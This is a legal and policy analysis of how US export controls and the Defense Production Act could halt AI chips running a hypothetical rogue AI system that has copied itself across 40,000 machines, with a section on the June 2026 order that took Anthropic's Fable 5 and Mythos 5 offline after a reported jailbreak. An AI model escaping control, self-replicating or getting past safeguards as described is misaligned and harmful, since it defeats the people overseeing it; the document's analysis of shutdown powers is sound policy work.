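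Under 15 CFR 750.8, BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke an existing export licence without notice. Suspending or revoking a licence stops shipments that have not yet left, but it does not by itself oblige a buyer to turn off chips that have arrived.

A temporary denial order targets a person or company instead of a product. Under 15 CFR 766.24, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement can issue one without first hearing the other side, if BIS shows that it is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. The order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can request a renewal. It normally bars the target from dealing in American exports and bars everyone else from servicing the exported goods the target already has.

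BIS used this tool against Aeroflot and two other Russian airlines in April 2022, after they flew American-made aircraft in breach of the new export rules. The orders cut the airlines off from American parts and maintenance, but they kept flying inside Russia. A chip that doesn't need its maker's help to run would also keep working under such an order.

A denial order would also be legally difficult to use in the worked case. A foreign data centre that bought its chips lawfully and then lost control of them to a rogue AI system is not obviously about to violate American export rules. BIS would need to identify a coming violation, such as an unlicensed transfer of the machines.

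### Limits on support by Americans

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what American citizens, residents and companies may do for certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence programmes. In *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified that these limits apply even when the goods are not subject to the EAR. BIS could therefore stop an American engineer from maintaining a wholly foreign chip for a covered military-intelligence agency.

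The regulations define support to include any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist a restricted end use. BIS can notify individuals or companies that a particular activity needs a licence, so these limits can take effect as quickly as those in an is-informed letter. When BIS restricted support for advanced chip factories in China in October 2022, American equipment makers withdrew staff within days.

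The worked case again presents a difficulty because the list of restricted end uses does not include an out-of-control AI system. Officials would have a better argument if they had evidence that the system was designing a biological weapon. The definition of support mentions storing and using things, so BIS might tell an American company that it would be supporting the weapons work if it knowingly left its machines on. Nobody has tested this argument, and a court might doubt that a company "supports" an AI system it is trying to get rid of.

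### General Prohibition Ten and the rogue copies

General Prohibition Ten comes closest of all these tools to a ban on running a machine. Under the matching offence in section 764.2(e) of the EAR, nobody may buy, store, use, finance or service an item subject to those regulations while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The prohibition binds foreign third parties as well as Americans, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes in a rule on goods shipped illegally to Libya.

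In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach this prohibition, because the chips had probably been made in violation of American export rules. BIS could give a similar warning about smuggled NVIDIA chips, and anyone who knew their chips were smuggled would have to stop using them or risk prosecution. But such a warning would not cover chips bought lawfully, because they involve no violation, and the owner may have bought all 40,000 chips in the worked case lawfully.

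The government could try treating the rogue AI system, rather than the chip, as the controlled item. As of August 2026 the EAR still listed the weights of certain advanced models as controlled technology, although the Trump administration's policy is not to enforce the January 2025 rule that added them. If a copy had gone abroad without a required licence, BIS could tell data centres that they may not knowingly store or use it. Because the prohibition also applies when a violation is "about to occur", BIS could tell an American owner the same thing if its machines were about to send out more copies. An owner who could not delete the system would then have to shut down the chips.

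There are good objections to this argument. A violation requires a person who did something forbidden, but a company that lost control of its system did not send the copies abroad in any ordinary sense, and no one else did either. The government would also have to abandon its non-enforcement policy and show that the model was on the control list and needed a licence for the countries it had reached. Still, this is the only reading of the export rules that would cover many of the 25,000 domestic chips without evidence of a weapons programme.

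### Keys that expire

BIS would have a much stronger legal basis for halting the chips if they could not run without regular permission from their maker. Its December 2024 rule on software keys, the codes that let a customer use software or hardware, covers both the first key and any key that renews the customer's right of use. Sending a key requires an export licence if sending the chip to that customer would require one.

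The rule applies even if the chip needed no licence when it was sold. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions on Semiconductors and Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that each new key counts as a fresh export, so later controls can affect products that customers already have. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) gives the example of a customer added to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The customer keeps the product, but its supplier needs a licence to send the next key.

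To halt the affected chips, BIS would impose a licence requirement on their renewal keys, refuse applications, and wait for the existing keys to expire. If the chips had been exported under a licence, BIS would also have to suspend or revoke that licence, because it would normally cover renewal keys until it expired, unless its terms excluded them.

The waiting time depends on how long each key lasts. In the table below, all 15,000 chips abroad in the worked case need keys, and their renewal dates are spread evenly over the period.

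| Time after the ban | Still running with 7-day keys | Still running with 90-day keys | Still running if no key is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12,857 | 14,833 | 15,000 |
| 7 days | 0 | 13,833 | 15,000 |
| 45 days | 0 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| 90 days | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |

About 2,143 chips would stop each day with 7-day keys, compared with about 167 a day with 90-day keys. A system that copies itself could probably move to other machines faster than the 90-day rate. The timing also depends on how often chips renew their keys. If every chip with a 7-day key renewed it once a day, each key would have at least six days left when the ban began, so no chip would stop for at least six days.

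Keys that expire quickly are riskier for the customer, because an outage at the maker could stop chips that are working normally. A maker might therefore prefer keys that last 90 days, while someone designing them mainly for emergencies would choose a few hours.

Withholding firmware updates would stop a chip only if it cannot run without the latest version. Otherwise the chip would keep running on its existing firmware, and withholding updates could make the emergency worse by leaving security holes open for the rogue system to use. A ban on all updates would also prevent the chip's maker from sending new firmware with a stop function. BIS could exempt that firmware or license it immediately, but neither step would require the maker to write it.

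BIS's rule also does not cover keys that unlock dormant functions in a product that already works, which BIS treats under separate policies. In 2024 BIS asked for comments on whether to address other kinds of keys and access controls. The rule gives BIS no power to demand a stop command, which ends the use of a chip instead of permitting it as the keys in the rule do.

### Could a licence require a stop command?

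BIS can attach conditions to an export licence. It could in principle allow a chip maker to ship to a foreign data centre only if the chips accept a stop command and the maker agrees to send it whenever BIS asks. It could also require the buyer to promise in its contract to shut the machines down on notice. The contract condition would work with NVIDIA's current chips, because the buyer's staff would carry out the shutdown.

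Such a condition would get around the main weakness of export controls, which is that BIS cannot ordinarily compel a maker to act. The maker would have accepted the duty in return for the licence, and breaking it would violate the EAR. Wilful violations carry the same maximum criminal penalties as under IEEPA. If a foreign buyer broke its promise, General Prohibition Ten could then stop other companies that knew about the breach from servicing or financing the chips.

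BIS already imposes demanding conditions on exporters, but they mostly concern where chips go and who uses them. Under the December 2024 rule, exporters can send some high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to certain foreign packaging plants without a licence only if they count the units that come back inside finished chips. If more than 1 per cent are missing and the exporter cannot explain why, it must report to BIS within 60 days of discovering the shortfall. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider licences for exporting NVIDIA's H200 chips to China case by case, with conditions that included independent testing in the United States and checks on remote users.

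None of those published terms gives BIS a way to turn a chip off, and the Chip Security Act would not require one either. An individual licence might contain such a term without the public knowing, because ECRA generally keeps licensing information confidential. But if the chips have no stop function, the term would have little effect unless it also bound the operator.

A licence condition would also cover too few chips. It could apply only to exports that need a licence, and BIS currently requires none for many sales of AI chips to close allies. It would not cover chips already abroad unless they needed renewal keys and BIS attached the condition to a licence for the next key. Foreign buyers might refuse the condition, for the reasons NVIDIA gives against kill switches, and buy from a Chinese maker instead.

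The chip maker could object that BIS was using its power over exports to obtain a power that Congress never gave it. The government would reply that because it may refuse an export outright, it may also allow the export on terms that reduce the danger. That reply is strong when the terms concern the exported chips. It would be much weaker if BIS licensed chips for France only on condition that the maker install switches in American data centres.

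### Remote access

A customer in another country can use an AI chip in Virginia over the internet without the chip moving. If this remote use counted as an export and needed a licence, BIS could order a cloud company to stop serving foreign customers. This matters for a halt because many customers of American data centres are foreign.

For years BIS held that giving customers remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. It took this position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, and that the opinions were still on BIS's website after the June 2026 order. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says that cloud companies have built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years.

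The wording of the EAR supports the older view, because it defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country. A customer who sends a question to a chatbot and gets an answer has received neither the chip nor the model. The opposite view is that the customer gets the chip's ability to calculate, which is nearly everything that matters about it. In the June 2026 order, the Commerce Department treated remote access to a model as a controlled release without waiting for Congress to change the law.

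The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument by giving BIS express power over remote access. Under the House bill, H.R. 2683, the test is whether use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. In February, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged senators to act on it in *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). The bill was still pending in Congress after the June order.

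While the bill is pending, its supporters' statements make the government's position harder to defend. Senator Dave McCormick (2025), a sponsor of the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors reach advanced American chips remotely. A company fighting an order to cut off foreign customers would quote him. The government could answer that a pending bill does not change the meaning of an existing law, and that Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's think-tank brief, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, is more cautious than McCormick, saying that present controls do not "clearly reach" rented computing. It also argues that the Senate text, S. 3519, defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

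If the bill passed, BIS could close foreign cloud accounts but could not stop a system running on its American developer's own machines. The cloud rules proposed under IEEPA have the same limit. A cloud company that cut off a foreign customer could immediately rent the same machines to an American one. The bill could help if a rogue system had rented computing through a foreign front company.

### Export controls in the worked case

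If the 40,000 chips needed keys that expire after 7 days, BIS could stop the 15,000 abroad within a week by blocking the export of new keys. This includes the 10,000 owned by an American company, because sending a key from California to the company's data centre in Ireland is still an export. The 25,000 chips in the United States, 62.5 per cent of the total, would keep running because sending them keys is not an export.

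The same ban would stop none of the 40,000 chips if they were like NVIDIA's, which need no key. BIS would have to pressure the people who run the sites. Officials could argue that the end use of the 10,000 chips an American company owns abroad changed when the rogue system took over, and that this was an in-country transfer for which the owner needed a licence. The owner would reply that it had changed nothing and was itself the victim. But it might well shut the machines down anyway, since it would gain little from fighting to keep running a system it did not want.

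The foreign owner of the other 5,000 chips has less to fear from American courts, but it probably wants to buy more chips. BIS could threaten to put it on the Entity List, which would make future purchases, repairs and updates depend on a licence that BIS could refuse. This threat may be the most useful way to apply export controls against chips like NVIDIA's. Its effect depends on the owner's long-term plans, though, and an owner that doubted the danger might spend several days negotiating while the system spread.

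For the 25,000 domestic chips, BIS would have only the untested argument from General Prohibition Ten, unless it had evidence of weapons work. It could deliver the warning by telephone within an hour, but if the owner refused to comply, officials would have to persuade a judge that a company breaks export law by continuing to run its own computers in Virginia.

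## The June 2026 export order that took two AI models offline

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off two of its AI models for every customer. A few hours earlier, it had received an is-informed letter that required a licence to give foreigners access to them. The order concerned software and did not require any chip to stop working. Still, it came close to an emergency halt, and officials who wanted to stop chips quickly might use the same kind of letter.

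### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

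Federal policy at the time relied on voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to share new models with the government before release and explicitly avoided a licensing regime, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Fortune (2026) describes a flurry of calls in which Anthropic argued, without success, that other available models could easily do the same things. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

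The order required an individual licence before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. Someone in the United States who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident is a foreign person, so the requirement also covered foreign engineers in Anthropic's American offices. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, set no end date and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

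On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

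On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The requirement, imposed three days after Fable 5 became available, had lasted 18 days. Anthropic began restoring general access on 1 July.

### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

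Officials believed the jailbreak gave the public dangerous hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites reports that concerns about unauthorized Chinese access were also a reason for the order. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort".

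Anthropic obeyed the order and objected to it on the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that this did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

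Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including its older Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had good reason to play down the finding, although outsiders could repeat the tests. The results also do not fully address the government's concern. If one request got past the safeguards, another might reach something more dangerous, and Anthropic concedes that making any model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The two sides disagreed about whether a minor bypass was enough warning or officials should have waited for evidence of a serious one.

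In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic reports that researchers from the centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap.

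Anthropic made concessions to get its models back online. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming work more often. The company also promised officials expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power for government research.

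### The legal grounds

Lutnick's letter cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), on interim controls for emerging technologies, and 15 CFR 744.22(b), on the risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

Section 744.22(b) allows BIS to act by letter, so officials can use it within an afternoon, but it is aimed at particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's requirement covered both a student in Canada and an intelligence officer in China. In an analysis on Mondaq, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

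The government could answer that the rule is meant to prevent diversion, because someone in Canada can pass a model's answers to someone in China. But people can pass on almost anything sent over the internet. If that possibility were enough to justify the rule, BIS could turn nearly any control aimed at a few countries into a worldwide one.

Section 4817 has no such tie to particular countries, but it has its own procedure. In an 18 June letter to Lutnick about the order, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before identifying the models as an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler said in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters do not require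 the sign-offs that licences do. His answer fits section 744.22(b) better than section 4817, since a general practice for letters would not excuse Commerce from a process that Congress wrote into the statute.

### Whether a model is a controlled item and access an export

The letter also treated an AI model as a controlled item. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce had controlled a model itself, rather than its weights or source code. Under ECRA, "technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, but Lutnick did not identify an item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The EAR's definition of technology has contained the word "models" since at least 1996, long before AI models like these existed.

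The weights are easier to bring under export law because they are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on the weights alone would therefore have affected the company's foreign staff but hardly any of its customers.

For the order to cover customers, Commerce had to treat remote access as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions on cloud software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule as further evidence against that reading. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, and BIS explained in the rule that a foreigner who merely sees an item briefly, or who could get access to a technology, has not necessarily received it.

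Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a version called object code, which people can barely read. With a lot of work, an expert can reconstruct source code from object code. The EAR still do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

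Rozenshtein suggests that the government would do better to argue that the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. Instructions for attacking a computer network might be information necessary to develop or use controlled hacking tools, and the user plainly receives them. But to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards let too many dangerous answers through, which is what the two sides disputed. The Harvard essay also objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make.

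Anthropic could also have argued that the EAR did not cover Fable 5, because they exclude software that its owner has already made widely available. The Harvard essay calls this defence plausible, but the defence does not fit well with the claim that customers never receive the software, since Anthropic gave many customers access to Fable 5 while keeping the model on its own servers.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, written after the letter's text was public, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's judgement is more persuasive, given how far the order departed from BIS's earlier position on remote access. A court that agreed with the essay might still have upheld the order's restrictions on sending the weights abroad or giving them to a foreign employee, since those acts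 are much closer to an ordinary export than answering a customer's question is.

According to the essay, IEEPA is an even weaker basis for the order. IEEPA's exception for informational materials might protect the model's answers, and the Treasury office that runs most IEEPA sanctions has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic negotiated with the government over the letter. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the United States on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225), asking the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement. Legion is an American litigation technology company with employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that its platform depended on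 the model, and that the order exceeded ECRA and IEEPA. The complaint also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

The government could have replied that Anthropic's decision cut off Legion's American staff from Fable 5, since the letter restricted only foreign access. Legion's Canadian employees weakened that reply, because they would have needed a licence even if Anthropic had kept serving Americans.

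Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms the dismissal. No court decided whether the order was lawful, so Commerce could send another company a similar letter without going against a ruling.

### From two models to 40,000 chips

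The is-informed letter NVIDIA received in 2022 restricted new sales to China, but Chinese customers could keep running the chips they already had. The letter to Anthropic led within hours to the shutdown of a product that people were already using. The effects differed because the owner of an NVIDIA chip can use it without further permission from NVIDIA, while Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls and has to answer each request. Its service therefore resembles a chip that needs a new key for each request.

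CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that Lutnick's order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. This problem extended to people who did not log in directly. A compliance guide on Mondaq explains that many companies build AI models into their own software, so a foreign employee's request may reach Anthropic through an automated tool.

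An order against foreign use of chips could likewise stop domestic use if a data centre could not tell whose work each machine was doing. But a cloud company that rents machines to businesses can identify its foreign customers more easily than Anthropic could identify foreign users among hundreds of millions. It might close the foreign accounts and keep the machines running for everyone else.

The shutdown also depended on Anthropic's willingness to comply. By Sacks's account, the company refused an informal request to withdraw Fable 5, then shut it down within hours of receiving a formal order. The threat of penalties probably changed its decision. Anthropic also had another reason to avoid a long fight, because it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing weeks earlier. It could have tried to keep serving verified Americans or gone to court, and either might have kept Fable 5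 running for some users.

Anthropic sued when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the label. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that she later ruled in the company's favour. A chip owner that doubted the danger could likewise sue, or obey only the narrowest reading of an order. If BIS sent an order with Lutnick's wording to the owner of the 25,000 domestic accelerators, the owner could stop giving foreigners access and keep running the machines for itself.

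Kessler told the House committee that BIS can restrict models whose developers bypass the voluntary process in the June executive order, S&P Global reports. BIS's tools work best while one company controls the model. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, anyone with enough computing power could have kept running a copy after the letter arrived. The worked case presents a similar problem, because the system has copied itself to other machines and no longer depends on the developer's servers. A letter could make the developer close its service to customers within an evening, but the copies would keep running.

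## The Defense Production Act: whether a power to direct production can stop machines

The President can use the Defense Production Act without a foreign threat, a foreign interest in the property or a shipment across a border, so the Act could in principle cover the 25,000 accelerators in the United States that IEEPA and export controls mostly miss. Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, to let the President move metals and factory time from civilian to military work. Because the Act is designed to get things made and delivered, it is an awkward basis for ordering machines to stop.

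### Powers that expire on 11 December 2026

The powers to compel companies are in Title I of the Act, which covers priorities and allocations. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply. Title VII contains definitions, a power to gather information and the rules for voluntary agreements with industry. Most of these provisions are temporary, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950.

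The recent extensions have been short. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the annual defense law of December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. On 2 September, President Trump signed a temporary budget law, described in Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, that moved the date to 11 December 2026. Unless Congress acts again, the President will have no power under Title I from 12 December.

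Congress has let the Act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The first lapse covered the whole Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush used older procurement laws to give military orders priority. Those laws concern supplies for the armed forces and would be little help in stopping a civilian data centre.

The pending DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the powers for longer, to 30 September 2031, and a House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding it to the annual defense bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains that the defense bill's future was uncertain after Democrats won both houses in the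 November elections.

H.R. 7688 would also let the President use Title I only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This condition would barely constrain him in an AI emergency, because he could declare a national emergency the same day.

### What counts as national defense

Under Title I the President may do what he deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Congress has gradually widened the definition of "national defense", as *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) notes. The current definition, at 50 U.S.C. 4552, includes military and energy production, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means physical or "cyber-based" systems so vital that losing them would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health.

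Two parts of the definition could cover stopping the rogue AI system in the worked case, and neither requires an enemy. If the system were attacking hospitals or power companies, stopping it would clearly protect critical infrastructure. If it were only spreading, officials could use the part that covers federal emergency preparedness, which includes measures to reduce the effects of a hazard on civilians, whether the hazard is an accident or something people caused.

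Before officials can use Title I for a programme that is neither military nor energy-related, a standing executive order requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to determine in writing that the programme promotes national defense. The Secretary could sign this determination within the hour, and a court would be unlikely to reject it if the AI system was doing real damage. The wording of the Act's powers is a much greater obstacle than the national defense requirement.

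### Priorities and allocations

Section 101 of the Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4511, contains both powers. Under the priorities power, the President can require a company to accept a government order and perform it before its other work. Rozenshtein (2026) describes this as queue-jumping in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Officials call such an order a rated order because the government marks it with a rating. The government regularly uses this power to buy defense goods, software and computer services.

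The allocations power lets the President "allocate" materials, services and facilities in the manner, on the conditions and to the extent he judges national defense requires. A chip is a material, a data centre is a facility, and renting out computing time is a service, so an allocation order could apply to all three. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Presidents have seldom used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, whom Rozenshtein cites.

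### Whether "allocate" can mean "do not use"

An order forbidding an owner to run its chips would have to be an allocation order. The government's strongest textual support is a Commerce Department regulation, 15 CFR 700.33, which describes the forms such an order may take. One form is a directive, which can require a company to stop making an item or forbid it to use particular materials, services or facilities. Commerce has therefore interpreted "allocate" to include forbidding use. Courts would consider that interpretation but need not accept it, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

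Wartime practice supports Commerce's interpretation. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 gave the President power to allocate materials and facilities in almost the same words as the Defense Production Act. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry during the war, issued "limitation orders" that restricted or banned civilian production. It stopped the manufacture of cars for civilians in February 1942 and closed most of the country's gold mines that October. Government lawyers would argue that Congress knew how broadly officials had applied the 1942 wording when it reused it in 1950.

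The Supreme Court upheld one of the harsher uses of the 1942 law in *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944). A fuel-oil dealer in Washington had delivered oil without collecting ration coupons, and officials barred it from receiving oil to resell for about a year. The dealer argued that this was a punishment the law did not authorize. The Court held that the power to allocate a scarce material includes the power to withhold it from a dealer who distributes it wrongly. By analogy, the government could argue that it was withholding computing power from a system that was misusing it.

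The nearest modern example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. On 3 April 2020 President Trump directed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to keep scarce protective equipment in the country. Within days, FEMA issued an order covering certain respirators, surgical masks and surgical gloves. Customs officers held each shipment bound for export while FEMA decided whether to buy it, send it back for sale in the United States or let it leave. Some manufacturers could keep supplying long-standing foreign customers if they had sold at least 80 per cent of their American output at home. FEMA used the allocations power to restrict what private owners could do with their own goods.

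The chips' owners would point out that all these orders moved something from one use to another, while halting a chip would supply nobody. The ban on civilian cars freed factories to build tanks and aircraft, the oil that Steuart could not sell went to other dealers, and the masks stayed for American hospitals. "Allocate" ordinarily means to share something out, and the Act's title, its history and almost every use of it concern increasing the supply of something the country needs. In April 2020, Trump used it to press meat-packing plants to stay open during outbreaks.

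The government could try to present the halt as a transfer, for instance by assigning the machines for two weeks to a clean-up team that would erase the rogue system and check the hardware before the owner resumed work. That would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "allocate" than an order to leave the machines idle, and it would probably describe what officials wanted to do. The argument would be weaker for machines the system had not reached, which officials would be shutting down only to stop it from spreading.

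In 1953 Congress barred the President from using section 101 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he makes two findings. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. A President could plausibly find that AI chips are scarce and critical, but it would be strange to use that finding to justify switching them off.

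The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute's wording requires them only for controlling general distribution in the civilian market. Ordering one company to stop 25,000 machines it already owns does not control the distribution of chips, so the government has the better reading on this point, at least for a narrow order. If officials shut down every AI chip in the country, the owners could more easily argue that the government had taken control of the market for computing.

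Commerce's own regulations also reserve allocation orders for cases in which priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would badly disrupt normal supply. An owner could argue that no shortage prompted the halt. The President might avoid this objection by issuing the order himself under the statute, but he could then no longer rely on the regulation that mentions forbidding use.

The major questions doctrine would make a broad halt harder to defend. Rozenshtein observes that the Act plainly authorizes some direction of the economy, so the government would start with a stronger argument than it had in the tariff case. He adds that this argument weakens as an order moves further from priority access to existing products. An order limited to machines the rogue system was running on would be a modest step beyond the 1944 and 2020 examples, and a court that saw the damage might well uphold it.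 A shutdown of the whole industry would go far beyond anything officials have done under the Act since the Korean War.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

An order to send a stop command raises the separate question of whether the Act lets officials demand something a company does not normally supply. That question arose in February 2026, in a dispute over military use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A January memorandum by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required all the department's AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by 27 February.

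Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have made. One was for Claude as it was, without the restrictions in the contract. The government would say that this was the same product on different terms, and that an allocation order can set the conditions of a service. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions were part of what it sold, and that it did not offer unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language "arguably tilts" this dispute towards the government, though he agrees with Charlie Bullock, who has written on how the Act applies to AI, that neither side is certain to win.

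Hegseth might instead have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards. Rozenshtein considers this much closer to demanding a new product. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have claimed that the Act can force companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make, but Baker finds no clear basis for that claim in the Act's text. The government could answer that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this, particularly under the major questions doctrine.

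The dispute led to the supply-chain-risk label that Anthropic fought in court, but it did not produce a ruling on the Act. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth could succeed without winning a lawsuit if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. A chip owner might likewise comply with a halt order of doubtful legality, but officials could not count on it.

### Ordering a stop command or new firmware

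To compel a stop command under the priorities power, an agency would place a rated order with the chip maker for the service of disabling a list of chips. Commerce's rules normally give a supplier 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, depending on the rating. For an emergency preparedness order, the agency can shorten the deadline to six hours if the hazard has already occurred.

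Under 15 CFR 700.13(c), a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms. Commerce can direct the supplier to accept anyway, so the rule is not a complete defence, but the statute must authorize that direction. The supplier could then raise Baker's objection that Congress never clearly authorized orders for new products.

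The outcome would depend on what the maker or operator already does for its customers.

| What the agency orders | Whether the company already supplies it | Strength of a priority order |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time on a cloud company's chips | Yes | Strong |
| A stop command, from a maker that disables stolen chips for their owners | Yes, but only when the owner asks | Arguable |
| A stop command, from a maker that has the key but has never used it | Probably not | Doubtful |
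| New firmware with a stop function | No | Weak |

A maker that disables stolen chips would argue that it does so only with the owner's consent. The argument over Claude's contract is similar, since in both cases the technical work is the same and only the terms differ. The government could add an allocation order setting the conditions of the service, including whose chips the maker must disable.

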